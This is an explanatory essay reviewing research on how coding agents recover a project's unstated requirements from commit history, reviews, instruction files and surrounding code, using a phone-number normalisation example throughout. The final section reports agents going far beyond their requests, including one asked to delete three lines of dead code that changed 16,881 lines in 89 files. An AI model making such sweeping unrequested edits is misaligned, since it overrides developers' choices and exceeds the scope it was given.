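Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often agents read old commits unprompted. The nearest figure comes from *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), which classified the actions in 143,209 recorded runs. Among the agents for which it gives a breakdown, `git diff`, `git status` and `git show` together made up 0.7% to 11.4% of actions.

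This category is a poor measure of how often agents read project history because it leaves out `git log` and `git blame`, and agents normally use `git diff` and `git status` to see their own unfinished edits. The share of Claude Opus 4.8 runs that tried one of the three commands after the last edit rose from 12.7% at the lowest tested effort setting to 66.8% at the highest, which looks more like checking its own work than reading history. A direct count should be possible with *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 agent sessions from public repositories that includes their Git operations.

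Agents don't need to investigate every line. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that queries the history only to settle a specific question about a possible project rule.

### When history misleads

A commit message can be wrong. In the poethepoet project, an agent's patch deleted the code that put line breaks at the end of the help text. A model later split the patch into commits and described the line breaks as "redundant" in a commit message. In one repair attempt, Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but it kept going back to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. The failing tests and the deleted code were better evidence than the message, which was only another model's guess about the purpose of the change.

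Messages may also leave out part of what a commit does. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 51,412 refactorings (changes to code's structure that should preserve its behaviour) in agents' commits, more than a third of them in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. If `git blame` leads to such a commit, its message may be unrelated to the line.

Many projects squash commits, combining all the commits of a proposed change into one. The Italian fix might then be part of a commit called "autumn billing update", along with 30 other edits. Jiang and colleagues tested something similar by merging neighbouring commits at random until half were left. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%, and it broke working behaviour more often. The merged commits kept all the original messages, so a squash that discards them would probably do more harm.

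Even an accurate reason can become outdated. Once the Android fix reached most phones, the crashes were no longer a good reason for OkHttp to do without ALPN. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* classified 4.4% of 252 messages as citing a change in the runtime or development environment, which can change again. An agent should find the condition behind a reason and check whether it still holds. For the Italian branch, this means checking whether the billing system still has Italian customers.

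Code can also survive because nobody looks at it. Suppose a person who rewrites `normalize_phone` would delete an unneeded branch with probability 0.3 and a needed one with probability 0.05. If the branch has survived three independent rewrites, the probability that it is needed rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If nobody has touched the function in ten years, that probability stays at 0.5. Edits elsewhere in the file don't raise it either, since the people who made them may never have read the branch.

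### What reviewers add

Before a project accepts a pull request, other developers often comment on particular lines. Sun and colleagues examined 14 sets of these comments, and only two contained any rationale. But those two covered alternatives the developers had considered, why they chose one, and possible side effects. No commit message in the sample recorded any of these. Fourteen reviews are too few to show how often reviews contain such information. The comments are also usually on the project's website, where an agent that has only the files and their history can't read them.

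Suppose a reviewer of the Italian fix had suggested a table of every country that keeps the leading zero, and the author had replied that the company only called Italy and the fix had to go out that day. An agent could then infer that the special case was a shortcut and that replacing it with a table would respect what both people wanted. It couldn't infer this from the code alone, because an author who had considered a table and disliked it could have written the same code.

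Review discussions also help distinguish one person's opinion from an agreement. If the author changed the code after a comment, at least two people probably accepted the point, but a comment that nobody answered is evidence of only one person's view. A comment's scope may also be unclear. For example, "don't special-case countries" could apply to one function or the whole project. If the same reviewer has made that comment on several unrelated changes, the wider reading is more likely.

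## Combining the sources into project rules an agent can follow

Sources of evidence about a project often conflict. In the phone-number example, the old commit message supports the Italian branch, while the lack of a test for Italian numbers counts somewhat against it. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds of 3:1 mean something is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75%.

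The question is whether the branch is deliberate, meaning that somebody added it because Italian numbers need the zero. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | branch is deliberate) ÷ P(evidence | branch is not deliberate)

The table starts at even odds. Its probabilities are illustrative guesses.

| Evidence | P, if deliberate | P, if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
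| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | | 1:1 | 50% |
| No test uses an Italian number | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5:1 | 33% |
| The branch has survived several edits to the function | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| The commit message mentions failed billing calls | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 30:1 | 97% |

The missing test halves the odds because a programmer who fixes a real fault often adds a test for it. The French test left the odds unchanged in an earlier calculation, but that calculation was about which rule its author had in mind. The message is strong evidence because hardly anyone would write about failed billing calls when adding a line for no reason. Even a deliberate fix has only a 0.2 chance of such a message, since Sun and colleagues found that most messages don't explain why anyone needed the change.

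The exact figures don't matter much. With a ratio of 5 for the message instead of 20, the odds would still be 7.5:1, a probability of 88%. But the result applies only to why somebody added the branch, and the company may have stopped billing customers in Italy since then.

### Evidence with a common origin

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the branch is deliberate. The general rule for two pieces of evidence, A and B, is

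P(A and B | deliberate) = P(A | deliberate) × P(B | deliberate, A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A is already there. The table gives the branch's survival a ratio of 3, which assumes that the people who edited the function had never seen the commit message. Suppose instead that they all read the message and trusted it. They would have kept the branch with probability 0.95 if it was deliberate and 0.9 if it wasn't, so its survival has a ratio of only 1.06. The final odds drop from 30:1 to about 10.6:1, a probability of 91%.

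The error can be much larger when the evidence consists of copies. Suppose there is no commit message, the odds start even, and five files contain the same Italian branch. If one such branch would triple the odds, five independent decisions would raise them to 243:1. But if somebody wrote the branch once and pasted it into the other four files, the odds are about 3:1. The same applies if five functions handle Italian numbers correctly because they all call one shared helper.

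Artifacts written by agents can have a common origin that is harder to notice. If one agent writes a function, its docstring, its test and its commit message in a single session, all four may reflect the same misunderstanding, so their agreement should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Separate sessions aren't fully independent either if they use the same model. A model that routinely checks every input for null will write the check whether or not anyone needs it, so the check has a ratio of about 1.

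### How much of a repository agents have written

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. In some projects, agents had co-authored most of the commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers 180 million repositories and reports 886,122 commits by Claude Code in 17,295 projects.

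Agents also write the artifacts that later agents use as evidence. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), agents made 7% of the commits that added or changed tests, and 17% in repositories created in 2025. Agents also help write the files that instruct coding agents. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 106,279 commits to these files, and 24.5% had a marker showing that an agent took part.

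These figures count projects and commits, so they don't show what share of a typical repository's lines agents wrote. They are probably also too low, because many agents leave no marker. A search of pull requests misses 79% of the projects where a search of commits finds Claude Code, while a search of commits misses nearly all projects that use Codex. So an agent can't assume that a person wrote an old commit just because it has no marker.

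Later fixes may not be an independent check. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted pull requests written by agents. Their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects, and 69.6% of the fixes came from the agent that wrote the original. If that agent misunderstood what the project needed, its fix may rest on the same mistake.

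Agent-written code can still be good evidence of what people want, particularly if a person asked for the behaviour or discussed it in a review. An agent reading the code needs to find that request or discussion and count it as one piece of evidence, however many files resulted from it.

### A rule with its scope, condition and exception

Working out the odds for every odd line would take too long, and the next agent would have to start again. He and colleagues built a tool, RepoNorm, that collects a project's norms before anyone gives an agent a task. A repository norm is a rule or convention about how people change a particular project. RepoNorm gives each norm four parts:

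n = (r, s, c, e)

| Part | What it contains | A norm for the phone-number example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r, rule | What a change must do | Leave out the leading zero in the international form |
| s, scope | The files it applies to | `phones.py` |
| c, condition | When it applies | The number is in domestic form and starts with 0 |
| e, exception | When it doesn't | Italian numbers keep the zero |

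An agent given only the rule and its scope would have a reason to delete the Italian branch, just as it would if given an invariant mined from French numbers. RepoNorm stores the source of the evidence separately from the scope, because a test can support a norm about the main program.

RepoNorm finds norms in two ways. Its explicit channel reads contribution guides, settings, instruction files and the scripts that run automatic checks. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", it extracts the rule "use pytest" (a testing tool), with the project's test folder as the scope and "when adding new tests" as the condition. The program first confirms that the quoted sentence is in the file. A model then checks whether the sentence supports every part of the norm. A norm that required developers to convert all old tests to pytest would fail this check.

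The implicit channel searches the code for conventions that nobody has written down. The researchers illustrate it with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Jinja's filters are functions that transform a value in a template. `first` returns the first item of a list, and `random` returns a random one. The two detect an empty list differently, but both then return a special "undefined" value that the user can configure.

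From these two, a model proposes the rule that every filter that turns a list into a single value returns "undefined" when the list is empty. RepoNorm then lists the functions in the file, inspects them (or a sample if there are too many), and labels each one as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the rule. But `sum` normally returns 0 for an empty list, and `join`, which combines pieces of text, returns an empty string.

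Five of the seven filters follow the rule. RepoNorm gives a model the two counterexamples, `sum` and `join`, and lets it revise the rule once. The revised rule covers only filters that select an item from the list, which excludes these two because they compute something new. A tool that only counted might report them as bugs, and an agent that "fixed" `sum` to match would break templates that rely on getting 0. RepoNorm also doesn't count `min` and `max` as two independent cases, because they share a helper function.

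Revising a rule to exclude its counterexamples can make it too narrow. A rule that named the five filters would fit equally well, but it wouldn't help an agent write a sixth. "Filters that select an item" is more useful because an agent can tell whether a new filter matches the description.

### What history can settle

Candidates from both channels then go through the same check, which uses the project's history only to answer a specific question. For Jinja, one such question is whether the "undefined" result survived when developers moved the asynchronous filters into the same file as the ordinary ones. (Asynchronous code can let other work continue while it waits.) The old commit shows that it did. RepoNorm counts the moved code and the commit that moved it as one piece of evidence because they have the same origin.

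History can't decide a case by itself. The tool accepts a norm only if the present files support it, and rejects one only if they contain a counterexample. It sets aside the cases it can't resolve for people to review. This policy prevents an agent from reviving a rule whose reason has gone. It seems strict for the Italian branch, where the commit message was by far the strongest evidence, but that norm has some present support because the branch is still in the code.

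The accepted norms go into text files, arranged by the folders they apply to. Each norm is listed with its evidence and labelled as required, recommended or merely observed in the code. The Italian exception would be "observed". An agent about to edit `phones.py` could first read the relevant file and check the evidence.

### What the norms changed

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six small Python projects. They identified 160 norms relevant to these tasks and wrote automatic checks for them, separate from the tests of whether the new feature worked. In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash, working without RepoNorm, added an option to a Jinja filter and passed all 171 functional tests. It also wrote tests and updated the docstring, but it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires.

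A second case is closer to the Italian zero. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, repairs certain malformed characters before passing text to its encoder. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks, its code skipped this repair. All 18 functional checks passed because none of them tested the new code with such characters.

The researchers calculated the share of applicable norms that each solution followed, then averaged it over the tasks. Contribution norms cover things like tests, documentation and style, while behavioural norms cover what the program does and how other code can use it.

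| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash, without → with | Qwen 3.5 Flash, without → with | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All norms | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Contribution norms | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioural norms | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Norms the task didn't fully state | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |
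| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks that passed those and every norm check | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

Nearly all the improvement is in contribution norms. Keeping the Italian zero would be a behavioural norm, and the changes in that category were small enough to be due to chance. The models already followed most behavioural norms without help, so there was little room for improvement, and the cases they missed may be unusual ones like Tiktoken's.

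The gains in functional success were also not statistically significant. DeepSeek solved 11 more tasks with RepoNorm, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, before correcting for the number of comparisons. It is mildly encouraging that all three models improved, but they worked on the same tasks with the same norms, so their results are not fully independent. Ordinary documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki raised functional success by similar amounts for DeepSeek and Gemini, but did little to improve compliance with norms.

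The model GPT-6 Astra rated 86% of a sample of 300 accepted norms as correct in every part. Two people rechecked 140 norms, including some from a less strict collection. They agreed with each other on 126 norms, and with the model on 114 of those 126.

The accepted set had 86% precision but fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms relevant to the tasks, or 21.9%. When another model reviewed the uncertain candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to 75.2%. Le Goues and Weimer faced the same choice between a cautious miner and a balanced one. The larger set seems reasonable for an agent that checks the evidence behind a norm before acting on it, though He and colleagues used only the smaller set in the coding experiments.

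RepoNorm took about nine minutes to prepare each set of norms. Agents that used the norms also processed a third more text while coding and took 25% longer.

### What developers put in instruction files

Developers can also write the rules down themselves in an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads when it starts work on a project. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found that 26.3% had at least one of these two files. Among the 89 most popular, 59.6% did.

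Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. In that sample, 75.9% of the files had instructions about testing, 70.8% had details of how to write the code, and 68.1% described the program's structure. Only 14.8% covered security, and 14.5% covered performance. So when a developer asks for a function to be "faster", the project will rarely have a file that specifies the required speed.

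Zarzycki used language models to divide the files into 341,852 statements. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules and 29.8% were descriptions. Most instructions (74.0%) came without a reason, and only 10.8% of the projects mentioned an incident or other evidence behind any instruction. The division into rules and descriptions is fairly reliable, since Zarzycki's own labels matched the models' 82% to 83% of the time. They matched only 43% to 50% of the time on the subject of a statement.

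An agent can't check whether an instruction still applies unless it knows the reason for it. "Keep the leading zero for Italian numbers" would be more useful with "because billing calls fail without it" added.

Studies disagree about how often developers update these files. Zarzycki found that projects had edited 81.8% of their instruction sets after creating them. In the collection by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files more than once, depending on the agent. But *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files never changed. Popular open-source projects probably get more attention than the average company repository.

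Even a regularly edited file may not stay correct. A typical commit to a Claude Code file adds 57 words, while the typical number of words deleted is below 15 for every agent, so old rules can remain beside new ones. Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow an outdated file even when the code contradicts it.

### Whether instruction files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. The tests used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added instruction files. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect.

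| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by a model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Provided by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | At most +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

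The agents acted on the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's structure didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, probably because agents can already find them by searching.

This experiment is weaker evidence about unstated requirements than about ordinary task success. For the new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each request as a detailed description with the expected behaviour and precise specifications. That was necessary for fair tests, but it removed many of the gaps that an instruction file could have filled. Agents also could get no credit in the tests for adding a changelog entry or following a naming convention. In a separate study, He and colleagues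 checked such things directly and found a clear gain in them but an uncertain gain in functional success, so the two studies are compatible.

Other experiments don't settle the matter. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examines how efficiently agents work with and without the file, and Zarzycki describes the results of controlled studies as mixed on both success and cost. He also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules helped as much as carefully selected ones. If that result holds up, some of the benefit may come from rules making the agent more careful in general.

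Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project. That excludes a list of the project's folders. The Italian rule qualifies under a generous reading, since an agent can find it in the history but may not look there.

### Measuring whether agents recover the requirements

A test result alone doesn't show whether a failed agent misunderstood the requirements or understood them and wrote faulty code. The benchmark SWE-RPG, whose OpenRefine task appeared earlier, is meant to separate these two causes. Its tasks are 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before starting work, and sorted the answers into six kinds of implicit requirement. The questions about `normalize_phone` in this table are invented.

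| Kind of requirement | Average number per task | A question about `normalize_phone` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should the cleanup change any results? |
| Business meaning | 0.60 | Does the company still bill customers in Italy? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | How often does the program call the function? |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | Do other functions rely on getting `None`? |
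| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Should country rules go in a separate table? |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | Do the entries in `CODES` include the plus sign? |

On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. The best combination, the agent program OpenCode with the model Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. Zhou and colleagues count requirements failures as a share of all runs, so the share among failed runs is higher. For example, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 39.3% of the tasks and failed on requirements in 40.5% of runs, which is two thirds of its failures. Codex with the same model solved 40.5% but failed on requirements in only 26.4% of runs. The agent program can apparently affect how a model fails even when the overall score hardly changes.

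A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the failures by comparing each failed run with reference answers. Its classifications matched people's on 46 of 50 sampled runs. But it assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent departed from those answers, and requirements are the first stage. A run in which the agent missed a minor requirement and later made a fatal coding error could therefore count as a requirements failure. The hindsight in the reference answers may further inflate the number of requirements failures.

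Maintainers may object to a broken convention that no test covers. METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, listed no newer comparison of this kind. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written which. They accepted only 68% of those.

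METR therefore scored the agents relative to 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. On average, these scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Unstated conventions explain only some of this gap, because the maintainers rejected some changes for not working or for breaking other code, and others for poor quality, including failure to follow the project's standards. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they might normally have required. In a smaller 2025 study, METR did count missing tests and documentation as faults.

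The 68% figure is a reason to be cautious about any answer key for implicit requirements. If maintainers reject nearly a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, some of the requirements an agent must meet depend on who reviews the change, or on how the project's standards have shifted since.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with written criteria for style, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the change stays within the scope of the request. Written criteria can cover requirements that are hard to turn into a test. Cognition sells a coding agent, so independent results would be more persuasive.

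A small, informal experiment shows why unstated requirements are awkward to grade. A developer asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, and the program passed a set of simple tests. On closer inspection, it had four problems. Two broke explicit instructions, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth let users commit and modify files outside the repository, which is dangerous, but the request hadn't mentioned it.

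A hidden test for the fourth problem would penalise the agent for breaking a rule nobody had told it about. Adding the rule to the request would make the test fair, but the task would no longer measure whether the agent could think of the rule on its own. A later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better overall in a few attempts, but its program still allowed access outside the repository in 75% of them. An evaluator could avoid this dilemma by leaving such rules out of the request and reporting compliance separately from functional success, as He and colleagues did for norms that the task didn't fully state.

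## When an agent overrides a preference it judges unidiomatic

An agent can find evidence of a preference and still act against it because it looks like a choice a good programmer wouldn't make. Code is unidiomatic when most programmers in that language would write it differently. `normalize_phone` has three oddities. Its loop builds the number one character at a time, where most Python programmers would use the built-in `join`. Its Italian branch removes a zero and then puts it back. The function also adds a second country code to a number that already has one.

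The loop is probably a habit, the doubled country code is almost certainly a mistake, and the Italian branch is deliberate. An agent that expects people to make many mistakes may change all three, which makes billing calls to Italy fail, while one that expects no mistakes keeps all three, including the bug that produces numbers nobody can dial.

### How expecting mistakes erases a preference

The noisy-choice formula shows how this happens. Suppose an agent has seen so much ordinary code that it assigns a prior probability of only 5% to a person wanting a particular odd form, and it then finds that form in a file. Someone who wants the odd form gains 2 by writing it instead of the usual one, and someone who doesn't want it loses 2.

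| β | P(odd form, if wanted) | P(odd form, if not wanted) | Posterior that someone wants it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.96 |

The code is the same in every row, but when β is low, the agent treats it as noise and relies on its prior, which comes from how other programmers write. So an agent that assumes the programmer is unreliable attributes the majority's preferences to them.

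### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The agent can't learn β from the programmer's past work alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so every pair with p(R) = π fits the evidence equally well.

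Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The noisy-choice formula has the same weakness. It depends on β multiplied by the value of a choice, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. A programmer who wants customers in alphabetical order and usually gets what they want will write the same code as one who wants them out of order and usually gets the opposite. Earlier calculations avoided this by restricting β to non-negative values.

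Here are four accounts of whoever wrote the Italian branch:

| What the programmer wants | How the programmer turns goals into code |
| --- | --- |
| Calls to Italy that work | Competently |
| Tidy code and nothing else | Adds pointless special cases by mistake |
| Calls to Italy that fail | Reliably does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Writes exactly this code, whatever the goal |

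The last two are absurd, and the obvious way to exclude them is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The fourth account is among the simplest possible, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The third is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. A realistic account of a person, with particular strengths and biases, is probably longer than the absurd ones. (They argue for that last step but don't prove it.)

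The commit message about failed billing calls has the same problem, because writing a message is also behaviour. It supports the first account only if people usually write messages that reflect their reasons. Nobody seriously doubts this, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people want or how rational they are that no amount of observation can supply. People often agree about which of each other's actions were mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. A coding agent's view of how often programmers err therefore comes partly from its designers and its training, and evidence from the repository can't fully correct it.

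### What assumptions about people can recover

The theorem doesn't specify how much an agent has to assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. Someone without that knowledge could just as easily conclude that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

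One experiment used simulated people moving around grid worlds, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted. A neural network had to learn what each person wanted and how they planned. When the network started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly, then adjusted, acting on the goals it inferred earned about 86% of the maximum reward on average. Without that starting assumption, the figure was about 3%. Showing the network some tasks with known goals worked slightly better, at about 90%.

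A fixed assumption was riskier. A version that assumed perfect planning throughout earned 87% when the person planned perfectly, but 8.5% when the same person's choices were noisy. Assuming that people are mostly competent and learning their errors therefore worked much better than assuming they are always right or assuming nothing. The test was easier than real use because each simulated person had the same bias on every task, while real people can be careful about billing and careless about logging.

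Bug fixes in a repository are something like tasks with known goals, because they show that the old code wasn't what the developers wanted. An agent could therefore check how often odd lines in this project later turned out to be mistakes, instead of using one error rate for all programmers.

Assumptions about particular biases can help too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with a person who smokes every day while wanting to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a free choice will predict the person's behavior well but get their values wrong. Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, in which a reward seems disproportionately attractive when it is close. In one test, somebody ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred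 the café, because the pattern suggested someone who sets out for the café and gives in to temptation on the way. A model without temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations for similar journeys, and they also gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Deadlines may have a comparable effect on programmers. If a project's guide asks for lookup tables but its developers keep adding special cases the night before a release, the special cases are better evidence that the developers were rushed than that they prefer writing code that way.

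Mistakes can even reveal a preference that good decisions would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward they value more, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the favourite. The clumsy Italian branch is useful in the same way, because a line that puts back a zero makes it plain that whoever wrote it wanted the zero.

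Some biases stay hidden no matter how good the observer's assumptions are. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. If an option works 80% of the time but the user registers only half of its successes, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased one whose option works 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart.

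Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and continues. They leave open whether watching alone could be enough. A coding agent shouldn't sabotage a developer's program to study them, but it can show them an Italian number that its cleanup would break and see whether they care.

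### When removing a branch is worth the risk

The agent doesn't have to be sure what an odd branch is for. It only has to decide whether removing it is a good bet. Let p be the probability that somebody needs the branch, g the gain from removing a useless one, and c the cost of removing a needed one. The expected value of removal is

(1 − p) × g − p × c

Removing a branch has a positive expected value only when p, the probability that the branch is needed, is below g ÷ (g + c), where g is the gain from removing a useless branch and c is the loss from removing a needed one. If g is 1, because the code is a little easier to read, and c is 50, because billing calls fail, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

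| Situation | Gain if useless | Cost if needed | Remove if chance it is needed is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any damage is obvious and easy to undo | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Failed calls cost 50, but tests catch 90% of such damage and a repair costs 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 14% |
| Failed calls cost 50, and no test would notice | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The same, but the branch is also a security risk | 20 | 50 | 29% |

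These figures are invented, but the threshold is low whenever a mistake does far more harm than tidiness does good. In the earlier table, an agent that considered the programmer's choices pure noise still gave a 5% chance that someone wanted the odd form. If "wanted" means "needed", even that agent should leave the code alone. The odds favoured the Italian branch by about 30 to 1, so removing it has an expected value of about −48.

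An agent can rarely tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, so in practice it needs positive evidence that the branch is useless, not just the absence of a known reason for it. In `normalize_phone`, the table of country codes could provide that evidence. If `IT` is no longer in `CODES`, the function returns `None` before it reaches the branch, so the branch has no effect.

The agent can also often avoid the bet. This version drops the clumsy step and gives the same result for every input:

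```python
if digits[0] == "0" and country != "IT":
    digits = digits[1:]
```

An agent asked for a cleanup can get most of the benefit with very little of the risk by changing the unidiomatic form and keeping the unusual behaviour. The request is much better evidence that the person wants the form changed than that they want the behaviour changed.

### Whether agents follow the code around them

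In the largest experiment on this question, agents mostly followed a project's existing habits rather than imposing their own. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and two GPT models. In most trials, the agent had to add an endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) to a small web program for tracking tasks.

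One study examined six choices, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, where the hidden tests accepted either option. In a project with no relevant examples, the agents shared a default for each choice and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite, the agents followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. For instance, without examples, they almost always turned priority numbers into labels with a dictionary lookup, the more idiomatic choice in Python. When the existing endpoints used a chain of `if` and `elif` conditions, none of 60 runs used the lookup.

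These trials are good evidence that agents can set their own preferences aside, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because the task description told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. The agents were also writing something new, and nobody had asked them to improve the old endpoints, so they had little occasion to override anyone's choice there.

The agents were less consistent when the codebase was less consistent. Three existing endpoints handled tasks, like the new one, and three handled projects. The researchers changed some of the task endpoints to an alternative form and left the project endpoints as they were.

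| Task endpoints with the alternative form | Runs that adopted it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| One of three | 21% |
| Two of three | 49% |
| All three | 96% |

When all three project endpoints used the changed form instead, and the task endpoints kept the original, agents adopted the change in only 4% of runs. The location of the examples also mattered. Sonnet copied a naming style in 11 of 15 runs when the file that lists tasks contained one example of it, but never when the other task files contained two. The experiment doesn't show why the list file had so much influence.

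A preference that appears in one place, like the Italian exception, may have little effect on new code nearby. An agent adding a function for fax numbers might not carry the exception over. This would be easier to fix than if the agent had deleted the original exception.

Written instructions were more reliable than examples. When all the existing endpoints used a different form from the one requested, a written rule produced working code in the requested form in 59 of 60 runs, and a code example did so in 38 of 60. Sonnet did not follow the example of text IDs in any of 15 runs. The comparison isn't quite fair to examples, because only the rule came with a statement that it took priority over existing code. In a separate test, a rule in the project's instruction file worked in all 60 runs.

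The clearest departures from precedent came from four open-source projects. Agents there had to choose whether to return data directly, as they usually do, or wrap it in an outer layer labelled `data`. When the existing code returned data directly, Zhu and colleagues found no successful run that added the wrapper. When the existing code used the wrapper, agents added it in only 148 of 210 runs, and on one project Sonnet left it out in all 30. Every departure matched the agents' own habit, which looks like a default overriding a local convention, although the agent again wrote new code and left the existing code in place. Agents also had to choose how to report errors, and they followed the local code in all 945 runs that worked and could be classified.

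### Edits beyond the request

Agents have more opportunity to replace what somebody chose when they work on existing code, as in studies of refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of dead code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another project, an agent asked to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test added so much defensive code that the developers had to tell it to keep changes to a minimum.

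These cases are not typical. The researchers examined 3,691 patches that agents had written for 128 Java issues, none of which mainly asked for refactoring. About 21% of the agents' patches included some refactoring, compared with 37% of the human solutions. The human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings each, compared with 0.66 for the agents' patches. The agents ran on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so current rates may be higher or lower.

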